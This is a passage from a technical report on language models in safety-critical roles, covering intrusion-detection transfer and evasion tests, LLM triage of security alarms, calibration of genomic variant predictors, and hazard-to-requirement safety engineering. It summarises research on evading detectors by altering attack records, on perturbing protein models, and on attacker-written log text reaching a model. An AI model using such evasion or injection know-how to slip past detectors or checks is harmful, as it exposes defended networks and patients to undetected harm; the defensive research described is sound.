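The score on the Canberra data barely changed, while the score on the Canadian data rose from almost zero to 0.812. A test on the training network therefore could not have shown whether the model depended on leaked clues. Removing the packet lengths also made transfer slightly worse at first, perhaps because they carried some real information about attacks as well as the clues. Checking features one at a time may miss a combination like this.

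However, the researchers chose the final set of 29 features because XGBoost did best with it on the Canadian data. This makes 0.812 an optimistic estimate for an untested network. It also favours XGBoost in the comparison, since RoBERTa had to use the same features. The researchers' evidence that transfer can fail is much stronger than their evidence that XGBoost transfers better than RoBERTa.

### Attacks altered to look ordinary

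RoBERTa did better than XGBoost when Atif and Ali altered the records of attacks to resemble ordinary traffic. They set the strength of the alteration on a scale where 1 makes the alterable features match average benign traffic. At a strength of 0.2, XGBoost's F1 fell to 0.619 while RoBERTa's stayed at 0.968. RoBERTa's lowest score was 0.888, at a strength of 0.4. RoBERTa flagged only 0.81 percent of the benign flows, which were unchanged, so it was not catching attacks by flagging everything.

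This result may not carry over to real attackers. The researchers changed the records rather than the traffic, and some altered records may describe traffic that would not work as an attack. On the other hand, they moved every attack towards the same average, and an attacker who adapted each flow to the detector might do better. They tested evasion only on the Canberra data.

A language model that reads raw logs is also vulnerable because attackers write some of the text it reads, such as the addresses they request from a web server.

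### New attacks and larger models

A detector can also fail on its own network when the attacks change. *A Systematic Comparison of Large Language Models Performance for Intrusion Detection* (Bui, Boffa and colleagues, 2024) tested BERT, a model similar to RoBERTa. Atif and Ali report that its accuracy was 98 percent when the test attacks resembled the training attacks, but 79 percent on attacks from a later period, which included new kinds. This version of BERT also received the name of the event from an existing detector. Without the name, accuracy was 88 percent on the familiar attacks and 73 percent on the later ones. Mistral-7B, a much larger model, did no better than BERT.

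Language models have improved a great deal since then, but the tests of larger models from 2026 mostly use computers' own logs or other detectors' alarms. It is still unclear whether a larger model would avoid RoBERTa's collapse on a new network.

*HIDBench* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on logs of what programs did on individual computers during staged attacks. The share of flagged items that were malicious averaged 100 percent on the easiest dataset. On the CADETS dataset, it fell from 84 percent in one exercise to 24 percent in a later, noisier one, and on THEIA it fell from 78 to 7 percent. The test was also easier than real use because the researchers cut each log down to a known attack plus an equal stretch of time before and after it, so the models never had to read a week of logs with no attack, in which every alarm would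 be false.

Models find attacks much less reliably when they have to search for them. In *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026) gave five models databases of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records and asked for the exact times of malicious events. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found an average of 3.8 percent of them. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* attributes the test to Simbian, a company with its own security platform. It also notes that models were limited to 50 database queries per hunt, which may partly explain the low figure.

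Models score far higher when they are given guided questions. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) asked models 31 questions about two staged intrusions, and Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9 percent of the points. But it earned 74.8 percent without the logs, when it saw only the questions and the answers to earlier ones, probably because this public test had appeared in its training data. Claude Fable 5 earned 88.4 percent with the logs and 19.9 percent without them, so its score is better evidence of skill at investigation.

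### Sorting another detector's alarms

Triage is a task between detection and explanation, in which a model decides which of another detector's alarms an analyst should see. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports that GPT-5 sorted 98 of 100 alarms correctly and passed on none of the 50 false ones. With only 50 false alarms in the test, the true rate at which it passes them on could still be nearly 6 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, an analyst would still see almost 600 false alarms per million flows from the detector that raised 9,999.

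In a larger test, reported in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1 a set of 1,247 alarms, 225 of them from attacks, and let it search the surrounding logs. It dismissed between 40.4 and 70.2 percent of the attack alarms across five common ways of organising the work. It often treated an empty search result as evidence that nothing had happened. In one set-up, it dismissed 98.6 percent of attack alarms when its searches returned nothing, compared with 30.3 percent when they returned something. Asking the model to check its own decisions made the results worse. One checking method corrected 25 wrong decisions but reversed 132 correct ones.

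Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which separate agents propose, challenge and judge each decision, and an empty search is not enough evidence to dismiss an alarm. It missed 3.1 percent of the attack alarms, and its other scores imply that it passed on about 1.2 percent of the false ones. If those rates held for the detector in the base-rate example, the analyst would see about 96 real alarms and 120 false ones per million flows, instead of 99 and 9,999. However, the researchers designed the system around failures on the same 1,247 alarms, and nearly all the attack alarms came from two kinds of scanning, so it could miss a larger share of other attacks.

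### Which failures matter

Missed attacks and false alarms need separate limits, because a detector can reduce either by allowing more of the other. A triage model that closes 40 percent of real alarms gives analysts a short and mostly accurate list, and nobody may look at the closed alarms again. Too many false alarms can be as harmful, because analysts who learn to ignore alarms will also ignore the real ones.

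Both limits have to hold on the operator's own network, with the share of attacks that occurs there. RoBERTa's false positive rate rose from under 1 percent on one network to 78 percent on another, and its score on the first network did not predict the rise. An operator therefore needs labelled traffic from its own network before relying on a detector, and a way to notice later changes.

A failure rate measured on a sample applies to inputs from the same population, so it is not enough evidence against an attacker, who can keep trying inputs until one gets through. A certificate of local robustness avoids this problem, but only if it covers the features the attacker can set.

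## Language models in genomics: why they are proposed and how they fail

A variant is a difference between a person's DNA and a reference sequence. Most variants are harmless, but some cause disease, and a clinical laboratory has to tell them apart. If it classifies a pathogenic (disease-causing) variant as benign, the patient may go undiagnosed or miss the chance to prevent the disease. If it classifies a benign variant as pathogenic, the patient may have surgery to prevent a disease they were never likely to get, and doctors may stop looking for the real cause of the patient's symptoms.

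Often the laboratory has too little evidence to decide. Many of the difficult cases are missense variants, which replace one amino acid in a protein with another. About 90 percent of the missense variants in ClinVar, a public database of variants and their clinical classifications, are of uncertain significance (Chen, Fayer and colleagues, 2026, *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors*), and doctors cannot use such variants to guide treatment. *Calibration of in-frame indel variant effect predictors for clinical variant classification* (Abderrazzaq, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 8,900 missense variants per person, about 470 of them rare, among 300 participants in a rare-disease project. A computer prediction is often the only evidence available for a rare variant, because a program can score every possible change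 before anyone has seen it in a patient.

### Scoring a variant by its probability

Some DNA models learn to predict the next token. Others use masked training, in which the model predicts hidden tokens from the sequence on both sides (Shu, Tang and colleagues, 2026, *A comprehensive survey of genome language models in bioinformatics*). Protein models learn from amino acid sequences in the same ways. Neither method needs disease labels, because evolution tends to remove harmful changes. These changes are therefore scarce in the training sequences, and the model gives them low probabilities.

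To score a variant with a masked model, a program hides the altered position and compares the probabilities of the altered and reference letters there:

$$S = \ln \frac{P(\text{altered letter} \mid \text{surrounding sequence})}{P(\text{reference letter} \mid \text{surrounding sequence})}.$$

Suppose the reference letter is G, the patient has an A, and the model gives G a probability of 0.95 and A a probability of 0.01. The score is $\ln(0.01/0.95) \approx -4.6$. At a position where the model gives G 0.35 and A 0.30, the same change scores $-0.15$. With a next-token model, the score is the log-probability of the whole altered sequence minus that of the reference sequence, because a changed letter also affects the probabilities of the letters after it.

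*RAGenome* (2026), which introduces a DNA model, tests such scores on ClinVar without training on pathogenic and benign examples. It measures success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen pathogenic variant gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Training without labels also makes a model easier to test fairly. For each tool, Abderrazzaq and colleagues had to remove the test variants that its developers had used in training, which left 1,783 of 3,625 variants for one conventional predictor. They could test the two protein language models on all 3,625.

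The score measures how unusual a sequence is, but an unusual protein may still work well. *Generative AI and Language Models in Human Genetics and Health* (Pinchevsky Itan and Itan, 2026) notes that protein models' scores often agree with laboratory measurements of altered proteins, but this does not guarantee that the models predict disease correctly.

### Protein models and DNA models

The best-established results come from models of proteins. ESM1b and ProGen2 learn from amino acid sequences alone. AlphaMissense, from Google DeepMind, also uses protein structure and data on which variants occur in the general population. All three can score only changes to proteins, and protein-coding regions make up about 2 percent of the human genome. Hegde, Nebel and Rahman (2025), in *Language Modelling Techniques for Analysing the Impact of Human Genetic Variation*, report that 90 percent of the variants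 that genome-wide association studies have linked to disease lie in the other 98 percent.

A DNA model can score a change anywhere in the genome. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes Evo 2, which was trained on 9 trillion base pairs. But in 2025, Benegas, Albors and colleagues wrote that DNA models had not yet shown a competitive edge on the human genome, especially in non-coding regions. In *A Phylogenetic Approach to Genomic Language Modeling*, Albors, Li and colleagues (2025) described the models' success at finding the parts of mammalian genomes that evolution has conserved as "mostly modest". *RAGenome* acknowledges that much older programs such as PhyloP, which measure how little a position has changed between species, already do relatively well on ClinVar.

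Newer models build the comparison between species into the network. GPN-Star, published in September 2026, takes as input matching stretches of DNA from many species and the evolutionary tree that relates them. *Predicting genome-wide functional constraints with GPN-Star* reports the best results so far on a wide range of prediction tasks, in both coding and non-coding regions. It also states that standard DNA models still fall short of classical evolutionary methods. Their weakness therefore seems to come from training on raw sequence rather than from scoring variants by likelihood.

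AlphaGenome, another Google DeepMind model, is not a language model in this sense. It takes a million letters of DNA and predicts laboratory measurements, such as how active a gene is, so a geneticist can see which process a variant might disturb (*Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*, 2026). In September 2026 the company released an atlas of predictions for any single-letter change, which Randolph and Hall covered in *New Google DeepMind atlas could transform our understanding of genetic diseases*. With three possible changes at each of about three billion positions, that makes roughly nine billion predictions, and nobody can check more than a tiny share of them by experiment. Pinchevsky Itan and Itan recommend using DNA models to choose which of a patient's non-coding variants deserve a closer look, but not as diagnostic evidence on their own.

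### Wrong calls and flattering tests

Predictors often contradict each other. *Comprehensive evaluation of AlphaMissense predictions by evidence quantification* compared AlphaMissense with existing computational evidence for a set of clinical variants. Of 3,550 variants with evidence of being pathogenic, AlphaMissense classified 430 (12 percent) as benign. Of 912 with evidence of being benign, it classified 144 (16 percent) as pathogenic. The existing evidence came from other programs, so these figures measure disagreement, not AlphaMissense's error rate. Still, either AlphaMissense or the earlier evidence is wrong in each of these 574 cases.

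Direct error rates depend heavily on the test. *Disease-Specific Prediction of Missense Variant Pathogenicity with DNA Language Models* (Ghadie, Sardaar and Trakadis, 2025) combined DNA models with a large graph of genes, diseases and drugs to predict whether a given variant causes a given disease. The best version identified 90.5 percent of the pathogenic cases and had a balanced accuracy of 85.6 percent, which implies that it also flagged about 19 percent of the benign ones. The base-rate problem from intrusion detection applies here too. If 4.4 percent of the variants were pathogenic, which is realistic for rare missense variants in disease genes, fewer than one in five flagged variants would be pathogenic.

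Even these error rates may be too low, because Ghadie and colleagues drew their test variants from the same genes as their training variants. They balanced pathogenic and benign examples within each gene during training, so the model gained little from memorising which genes are dangerous, but it could still have learned facts about each gene that would not help with a new one. They also tested the model on variants that laboratories submitted later, but these may have come from the same genes. Including training variants in a test can greatly inflate the results. Abderrazzaq and colleagues describe an earlier comparison of predictors that had not removed training variants, in which the tools performed substantially worse on a smaller set of new variants.

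Uneven sampling of ancestries is a further source of error. Pinchevsky Itan and Itan warn that many genomic models learn from imperfect reference genomes and from datasets that over- or under-represent some ancestries. AlphaMissense, for example, uses variants in gnomAD, a database of variants in the general population, as a stand-in for harmless ones. A harmless variant that is common only in a poorly sampled population may be missing from the database, which would make the model less likely to score it as benign. An overall AUROC would barely reflect this error if the test data had the same gap.

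*SafeGenes* (Zhan and Moore, 2025) measured how far small, deliberate manipulations changed the scores of protein models fine-tuned to recognise variants behind heart-muscle disease and arrhythmia. For heart-muscle disease, the AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.62 in one analysis and from 0.78 to 0.73 in another. For arrhythmia, it fell only from 0.80 to 0.78. Every model tested lost accuracy, and a targeted manipulation raised the scores of some benign variants while leaving those of pathogenic variants almost unchanged. The manipulations changed numbers inside the model, not the letters of the sequence, so ordinary genetic variation would not reproduce them. They matter more for a laboratory whose software someone could tamper with. Ruling out such instability would require a certificate of local robustness.

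### Turning a score into graded evidence

In clinical genetics, a predictor's output alone is not enough to establish that a variant causes disease. Many laboratories follow joint rules from two professional bodies, the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP) and the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG). These rules combine several kinds of evidence, such as how common the variant is, whether it is inherited along with the disease in families, and what it does in laboratory experiments. In a points-based version of the rules, each piece of evidence earns up to 8 points towards pathogenic or 8 towards benign. *A scalable approach to resolving variants of uncertain significance* classifies a variant as uncertain at a total of 0 to 5 points, likely pathogenic at 6 to 9, and pathogenic at 10 or more. Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues describe the next edition, which uses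 points throughout, in *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*. Laboratories are piloting that draft, and ClinGen's *SVCv4 Pilot Calculator* carries a warning against clinical use.

The 2015 rules gave computer predictions the lowest grade, "Supporting", which is worth one point. The rules set no cut-offs, so laboratories often used the ones that developers suggested. *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification and ClinGen recommendations* (Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues, 2022) replaced this practice with a calibration for ClinGen, a consortium that sets standards for interpreting variants.

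They started from 11,834 rare missense variants that ClinVar listed as pathogenic or benign, leaving out variants in the tools' training data where they could obtain that data. They estimated from population data that 4.41 percent of rare missense variants in disease genes are pathogenic. This is the prior probability, the chance that a variant is pathogenic before anyone looks at its score.

For each possible score $s$, they then took the known variants with similar scores, usually at least 100 of them, and estimated the local likelihood ratio

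$$\mathrm{lr}(s) = \frac{p(s \mid \text{pathogenic})}{p(s \mid \text{benign})}.$$

A ratio of 5 means that pathogenic variants get scores near $s$ five times as often as benign variants do. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the posterior odds, which take the score into account.

Each grade of evidence requires a minimum ratio. To allow for chance, Pejaver and colleagues resampled their data 10,000 times and computed a one-sided 95 percent confidence bound for the ratio. They assigned a grade to a score only if the bound met the grade's minimum at that score and at every more extreme score. They then checked the thresholds on 9,114 variants that ClinVar added during the following year.

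The first study covered 13 tools, none of them a protein or DNA language model. Bergquist, Stenton and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration of additional computational tools expands ClinGen recommendation options for variant classification*, applied the method to AlphaMissense and ESM1b. In the table, the ratios and probabilities for 3 points come from the same formula as the others.

| Points | Likelihood ratio | Probability of being pathogenic | AlphaMissense score | ESM1b score |
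| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +4 (Strong) | at least 33.5 | at least 61% | 0.990 or more | −24.0 or less |
| +3 | at least 13.9 | at least 39% | 0.972 to 0.989 | −23.9 to −14.0 |
| +2 (Moderate) | at least 5.79 | at least 21% | 0.906 to 0.971 | −13.9 to −12.2 |
| +1 (Supporting) | at least 2.41 | at least 10% | 0.792 to 0.905 | −12.1 to −10.7 |
| 0 | | | 0.170 to 0.791 | −10.6 to −6.4 |
| −1 (Supporting) | at most 0.416 | at most 1.9% | 0.100 to 0.169 | −6.3 to −3.2 |
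| −2 (Moderate) | at most 0.173 | at most 0.8% | 0.071 to 0.099 | −3.1 to 8.7 |
| −3 | at most 0.072 | at most 0.3% | 0.070 or less | 8.8 or more |

The developers' own cut-offs for calling a variant pathogenic, 0.564 for AlphaMissense and −7.5 for ESM1b, both fall in the row that counts as no evidence of disease under this calibration, even though an ESM1b score of −7.5 means that the model assigns the altered amino acid a probability about 1,800 times lower than the original. An older tool, CADD, did worse. Its usual cut-off of 20 flagged 65 percent of rare variants in the general population as damaging, and Pejaver and colleagues found that a score of 20 was moderate evidence that a variant is benign.

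Bergquist and colleagues found that the new tools were at best modestly better than the four that ClinGen already recommended. The Strong grade for ESM1b is mostly theoretical, since no variant in the later ClinVar set scored as low as −24.

### From prior to posterior

Suppose a patient has a rare missense variant with an AlphaMissense score of 0.95. The prior odds are $0.0441/0.9559 = 0.0461$. The score is in the Moderate range, so the likelihood ratio is at least 5.79, and the posterior odds are at least

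$$0.0461 \times 5.79 = 0.267.$$

That is a probability of $0.267/1.267$, or about 21 percent. A variant with a score of 0.95 may well be benign, even though 0.95 looks close to certainty on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose a laboratory experiment provides Strong evidence, with a ratio of 33.5. The odds rise to $0.267 \times 33.5 \approx 8.9$ and the probability to about 90 percent. The variant now has 2 + 4 = 6 points and is classified as likely pathogenic. AlphaMissense alone could not have produced this classification, because its highest scores earn only 4 points.

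Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent among pathogenic variants and among benign ones. A variant in a critical part of a protein, for instance, earns points for its position, and a predictor may give it a high score for the same reason. Pejaver and colleagues therefore limit the total from these two sources to 4 points. They also advise laboratories to choose one predictor before seeing any scores, because a laboratory that consulted several could pick the most extreme score. *AI-Assisted WES Variant Interpretation in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* warns against treating agreement between predictors as independent evidence, since they may share underlying data.

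The limit is much looser for benign classifications. In the points system, a total of −1 makes a variant likely benign, and Pejaver and colleagues suggest that a Moderate benign score could justify that label on its own. But Bergquist and colleagues write that clinical standards always require several lines of evidence for a rare variant. A laboratory that followed the looser reading could dismiss a pathogenic variant solely because its AlphaMissense score was 0.08.

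### What the calibration does not cover

The thresholds are averages over about two thousand genes, and suitable thresholds differ between genes. *ACMG/AMP interpretation of BRCA1 missense variants* calibrated AlphaMissense for BRCA1 alone, a gene in which pathogenic variants greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. In that calibration, scores up to 0.65 counted as evidence that a variant is benign, and scores from 0.75 as evidence that it is pathogenic. A score of 0.60 for a BRCA1 variant therefore means likely pathogenic by the developers' cut-off, is uninformative under the genome-wide calibration, and means probably benign according to the BRCA1 study.

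The prior also differs between genes. Chen and colleagues estimated it for 648 genes and got values from almost zero to 32 percent. If the likelihood ratio stays at 5.79, the score of 0.95 from the example gives a probability of about 5 percent in a gene with a prior of 1 percent, and 73 percent in a gene with a prior of 32 percent. Researchers also disagree about the prior for the genome as a whole. *Prediction of human missense variant effects from functional evidence* calibrated the same two models with a prior of 10 percent, which would give the example a probability of 39 percent.

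Chen and colleagues set separate thresholds for each gene with enough known variants. For the cancer gene MSH2, the genome-wide thresholds for REVEL, a predictor that combines other tools' scores, gave evidence in the right direction for 53 percent of known variants. The gene's own thresholds raised this to 93 percent, though that may be optimistic because the same variants were used to set them. The benefit is less certain for AlphaMissense. Its gene-specific thresholds did at least as well as the genome-wide ones in 64 of 98 genes, but this result was not statistically significant. Only about 3 percent of disease genes have enough known variants for their own calibration with any of the tools. For the others, Chen and colleagues pooled variants from similar parts of different proteins.

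The thresholds in the table also apply only to missense variants. Hegde and colleagues found no work on substitutions that change several bases at once, and much less on insertions and deletions than on single-letter changes. Abderrazzaq and colleagues calibrated eight tools, including ESM1b and ProGen2, for insertions and deletions of up to 50 bases that leave the rest of the protein intact. None reached Strong evidence for pathogenic. Both language models reached 3 points for pathogenic deletions, but ESM1b did not reach even one point for benign, so a laboratory could use it as evidence that a deletion is pathogenic but not that it is benign. PROVEAN, an older program that uses no machine learning, also reached 3 points for pathogenic deletions, and Strong evidence for benign ones.

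Insertions need their own thresholds, partly because their prior is only 0.8 percent, compared with 4.6 percent for deletions. Likelihood scores may also fall even when an insertion is harmless, because each extra amino acid multiplies the probability of the sequence by another number below 1.

None of these ClinGen-style calibrations covers a DNA language model, so a likelihood score from Evo 2 or GPN-Star for a non-coding variant cannot be looked up in the table, however extreme it is.

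The known variants are an imperfect standard. Laboratories may have used a predictor to classify some of them, in which case the calibration partly compares the predictor with itself. Pejaver and colleagues ask laboratories to record the exact tool, version and score behind each classification so that later studies can exclude such cases. The version also matters because a retrained model can give the same variant a different score, and the old thresholds would then no longer apply. Calibration depends on new cases resembling the reference cases, as does conformal prediction, which turns scores into sets of possible labels with a stated error rate. A patient whose ancestry or disease is rare in ClinVar may not resemble those reference cases, and the score would not show this.

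## From a hazard to a requirement that can be checked

Safety engineers have to turn what they know about a model's failures into a property that can be verified. They list the hazards, trace which of the model's outputs contribute to each, decide how often each hazard may occur, and write a property that keeps its frequency below that limit. A mistake at any step carries over into the proof, because a verifier does not check whether the property itself is correct.

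### Tracing a hazard back to an output

Two older methods focus on parts that fail. A fault tree starts from an accident and works down through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Failure modes and effects analysis starts from each part and traces what happens if it fails. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the method behind Thomas's definition of a hazard, focuses on how the process is controlled. According to *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), most accidents in complex, software-intensive systems begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control rather than a broken component. This fits language models well, because a model that outputs "open" at 93.1 percent has not broken and has computed exactly what its weights imply.

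*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes STPA as working backwards from losses to hazards, then to constraints that prevent the hazards, and then to controllers that enforce the constraints. For the tank, the loss is injury or damage from a spill, the hazard is a level above 100 percent, and the constraint is that the level never gets there. The engineer then considers four ways in which a command to the valve can be unsafe:

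- No command arrives, because a call to the model fails while the tank is filling.
- The command is wrong for the situation, such as "open" at 93 percent.
- The command comes at the wrong time. The model correctly answers "closed" at 91 percent, but takes 73 seconds.
- The command lasts for the wrong time. An "open" that was correct at 88 percent stays in force for two minutes instead of one.

Without a float switch, all of these overflow the tank, but only the "open" at 93 percent is an error in the model's output. A test that scores the model's answers would miss the rest. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* found similar hazards in a tool that uses a language model to write hazard analyses. They included a model call that nobody logged and a report emailed while validation errors were unresolved. A better model would not remove these hazards, because they come from the software around it.

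For an intrusion detector, the hazard is an intruder whom no analyst is investigating, and both missed attacks and false alarms contribute to it. For a variant classifier, the hazard is a report that wrongly classifies a variant as pathogenic or benign. Even a correct report can become hazardous if new evidence later changes the classification and nobody tells the patient.

### How often is tolerable

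Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Engineers can rarely reduce it to zero, so they reduce it until it is tolerable. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electrical and programmable safety systems, sorts the targets for safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The target is a probability of failing when needed for a function that acts only occasionally, such as the float switch, and a rate of dangerous failures per hour for one that acts continuously.

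| Level | Probability of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| SIL 2 | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| SIL 3 | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| SIL 4 | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

Suppose the tank's owner tolerates one overflow in 1,000 years, and the model's errors would cause one every two years if nothing stopped them. The float switch may then fail at most once in 500 demands, which is within SIL 2. Without the switch, the model alone would have to meet the limit of about $1.1 \times 10^{-7}$ overflows per hour. At one decision a minute, that allows one dangerous output in 526 million. With the switch, about one in a million is enough. An error rate of one in a thousand would be excellent on a benchmark, but it is far too high in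 either case if most of the errors are dangerous.

Only dangerous failures count towards these limits. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a system can be safe without being reliable, or the reverse. For example, a model that needlessly shuts the inlet twenty times a day is unreliable, but these shutdowns will not make the tank overflow.

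Aviation also requires more severe failures to be rarer, with classes that run from minor to catastrophic (*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, 2026). *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives a target for a neural network from such a class. The network looks for No Entry signs in images from a camera on a taxiing aircraft so that the system can alert the crew. Losing the alert counts as a minor failure because the pilots also look out for signs, and a minor failure may have a probability of up to $10^{-3}$ per flight hour. An earlier fault tree allotted $4 \times 10^{-4}$ per flight to missed signs. Pai halves this to allow for an average of two signs in a four-hour flight.

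The remaining $2 \times 10^{-4}$ applies to the network together with the software around it, which confirms a sign when enough of 12 successive images, say six, contain a detection. If misses in different images were independent, the network could miss the sign in 12 percent of images and still meet the target. But a dirty or badly lit sign is hard to recognise in every image. If the network always missed a sign either in all 12 images or in none, it could miss the sign in at most 0.02 percent of images. The allowed miss rate therefore differs by a factor of 600 depending on how errors are assumed to cluster, and average accuracy does not measure that clustering.

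### Why the bands fit a language model badly

The numbers in the SIL table suit hardware. Relays wear out at unpredictable times, so a manufacturer can run a thousand of them and measure how often they fail. Software failures are systematic. ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international report on AI in safety functions, defines a systematic failure as one with a definite cause that only a change to the design or process can remove (available as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems*, 2024). *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that measuring software safety through random failures is infeasible and would not uncover the underlying design faults.

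Safety standards therefore control how engineers develop software, and require stricter methods for more dangerous functions. According to Pai, aviation guidelines deliberately set levels of rigour for software rather than failure probabilities.

This approach assumes that engineers write a specification first and can trace each part of the program back to it. With a trained model, the training data largely replace the specification, as the Bureau of Indian Standards text notes. Nobody can point to the part of the model that prevents a particular hazard, and examples added to prevent one hazard may make the model handle another less well. A language model doesn't wear out like a relay, but its developers can't review it line by line as they would a conventional program.

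A failure probability still makes sense for a language model, but it needs another definition. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, uses the operational profile, which gives the probability $P_{\text{op}}(x)$ that input $x$ occurs in use. For a deterministic program, the failure probability is the total probability of the inputs on which it fails. For a model with sampled outputs, the natural version is

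$$p = \sum_x P_{\text{op}}(x)\,\Pr[\text{dangerous output} \mid x].$$

The result depends on the user as much as on the model. Two plants could run the same model and have very different failure rates if one keeps its tank half full and the other keeps it at 89 percent.

The number of faults that testers find does not determine the failure rate. Zhao cites a study of nine IBM software products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults would lower the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would lower it by 0.2.

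The simplest way to estimate $p$ is to draw test inputs from the operational profile and count failures. This requires independent trials, a fixed system and an accurate judge of each outcome. Zhao argues that all three conditions are harder to meet with language model services. Earlier turns in a conversation affect later ones, rewording a request can change the answer, and a change to the service can make old evidence less relevant. Independence is also a problem for the valve, because readings a minute apart are often similar, and a model that is wrong at one may well be wrong at the next.

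### Four forms of property

The properties in this table could serve as requirements for the three uses. The numbers are only examples, and in practice they would come from the hazard analysis.

| Form | Valve | Intrusion detector | Variant classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forbidden outputs | The output never contains "open" when the reading is 90 or more. | The output never contains a command to close an alarm from a safety controller. | The report never labels a variant "benign" or "likely benign" on a predictor's score alone. |
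| Limit on a quantity | The level never exceeds 100 percent. | The verdict arrives within two seconds of the end of the flow. | The predictor's score and the variant's position together earn at most 4 points. |
| Unchanged decision | From 90.5 percent upwards, a sensor error of up to 0.5 points does not change the decision. | Adding up to 10 percent more bytes to a known attack does not change "attack" to "benign". | Supplying the opposite strand of the same DNA does not change the grade of evidence. |
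| Limit on probability | At any reading of 90 or more, "open" has a probability of at most one in a million. | On this network, at most one benign flow in 10,000 raises an alarm, and at most one attack flow in 20 raises none. | Of the variants reported as likely benign, at most one in 100 is pathogenic. |

Nazeri and colleagues define the first form with a set $\Lambda$ of forbidden outputs that no continuation can leave:

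$$y \in \Lambda \ \text{ and } \ y \text{ is a prefix of } \hat{y} \;\Rightarrow\; \hat{y} \in \Lambda.$$

Once the model has written a forbidden beginning, nothing it adds can undo the violation, so a verifier can stop there and count every continuation as bad. But defining violations this way excludes rules that later text can satisfy, such as "every classification comes with a reason", since the reason may come at the end. It also excludes requirements that something eventually happen, which engineers write in temporal logic, a notation for statements about order and time.

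A rule about the order of a model's outputs can be stated exactly even if the model never learned it as a rule. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) examines a small model that plans the manufacture of metal parts. A valid plan has exactly one shaping operation, then any number of cutting operations, then any number of finishing operations. One version of the model had 100 percent accuracy on its test set when it always chose the most probable next token, but it gave over 9 percent of its probability to outputs that this method never produces. Some of those outputs may be valid plans, but the test score could not show how many broke the rule. A specification should therefore state both which outputs are forbidden and how the software chooses tokens.

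A limit on a physical quantity, such as a tank level, relates most directly to the harm, but verifying it requires a world model. Detectors and variant classifiers have no such quantity to limit, so the table uses a delay and a points total for them.

A requirement that a decision stay unchanged must specify which input changes it covers and how large they may be. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) argues that the size should come from an analysis of failures in the whole system. For the valve, this could mean basing it on the sensor's accuracy. The requirement must also allow the decision to change when it should. If no change of 0.5 points could alter the valve's decision, the model would have to give the same answer at every level from 0 to 100, because any two levels can be connected by steps of 0.5 points or less. The example in the table therefore starts at 90.5.

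A limit on probability can apply to any of the other forms, and for a sampled model it is often the only honest option.

### Can anyone write down the hazards that matter?

A common objection to verifying AI systems accepts that the proofs are correct and doubts that they establish safety. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A proof covers only what the specification says.
2. Some of the hazards that matter resist exact statement.
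3. So a model can have every property that engineers have proved and still be unsafe.

The first premise is true by definition, for bridges as well as language models, and the tank with the stuck sensor is an example.

The second premise is true of some hazards and false of others. "The voltage at this terminal stays below 253 volts" gives a number, a unit and a place, so an engineer can check it with a meter. Checking "The model writes no harmful text" requires a judgement about what is harmful, and Nazeri and colleagues allow this to be made with a list of banned words, a trained classifier or human moderators. A word list is exact but misses harmful advice written in ordinary words. Classifiers and people handle meaning better, but they make mistakes, so the certificate covers the labels they assign rather than the harm itself.

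How much this matters can be calculated. Suppose a certificate limits the probability that the judge flags an output to $q$, and the judge misses a share $m$ of harmful outputs. The true probability of harm is then at most

$$p \le \frac{q}{1-m}.$$

With $q = 0.001$ and a judge that misses 20 percent of harmful outputs, the limit rises only to 0.00125. With a judge that misses 90 percent, it rises to 0.01. A certificate can therefore still be useful when the judge is fallible, provided that somebody has measured $m$ on outputs like this model's. The judge may also flag harmless outputs. If it flags 1 percent of them, even a harmless model has $q = 0.01$, and this method cannot certify a limit much lower than that.

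Sameness of meaning is harder still. A language model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and a verifier can try to prove that the decision is the same for all vectors within a given distance. But words that appear in similar contexts tend to get similar vectors, and opposites such as "open" and "closed" often appear in similar contexts. A region wide enough to include a synonym may therefore include an opposite too, and the property would then require the same decision for both. Most points in the region correspond to no word, and a harmless rewording of the whole sentence may lie far outside it. Distance is a much better measure for a sensor reading or a byte count, because a difference of half a percentage point of level in the proof corresponds to the same difference in the plant.

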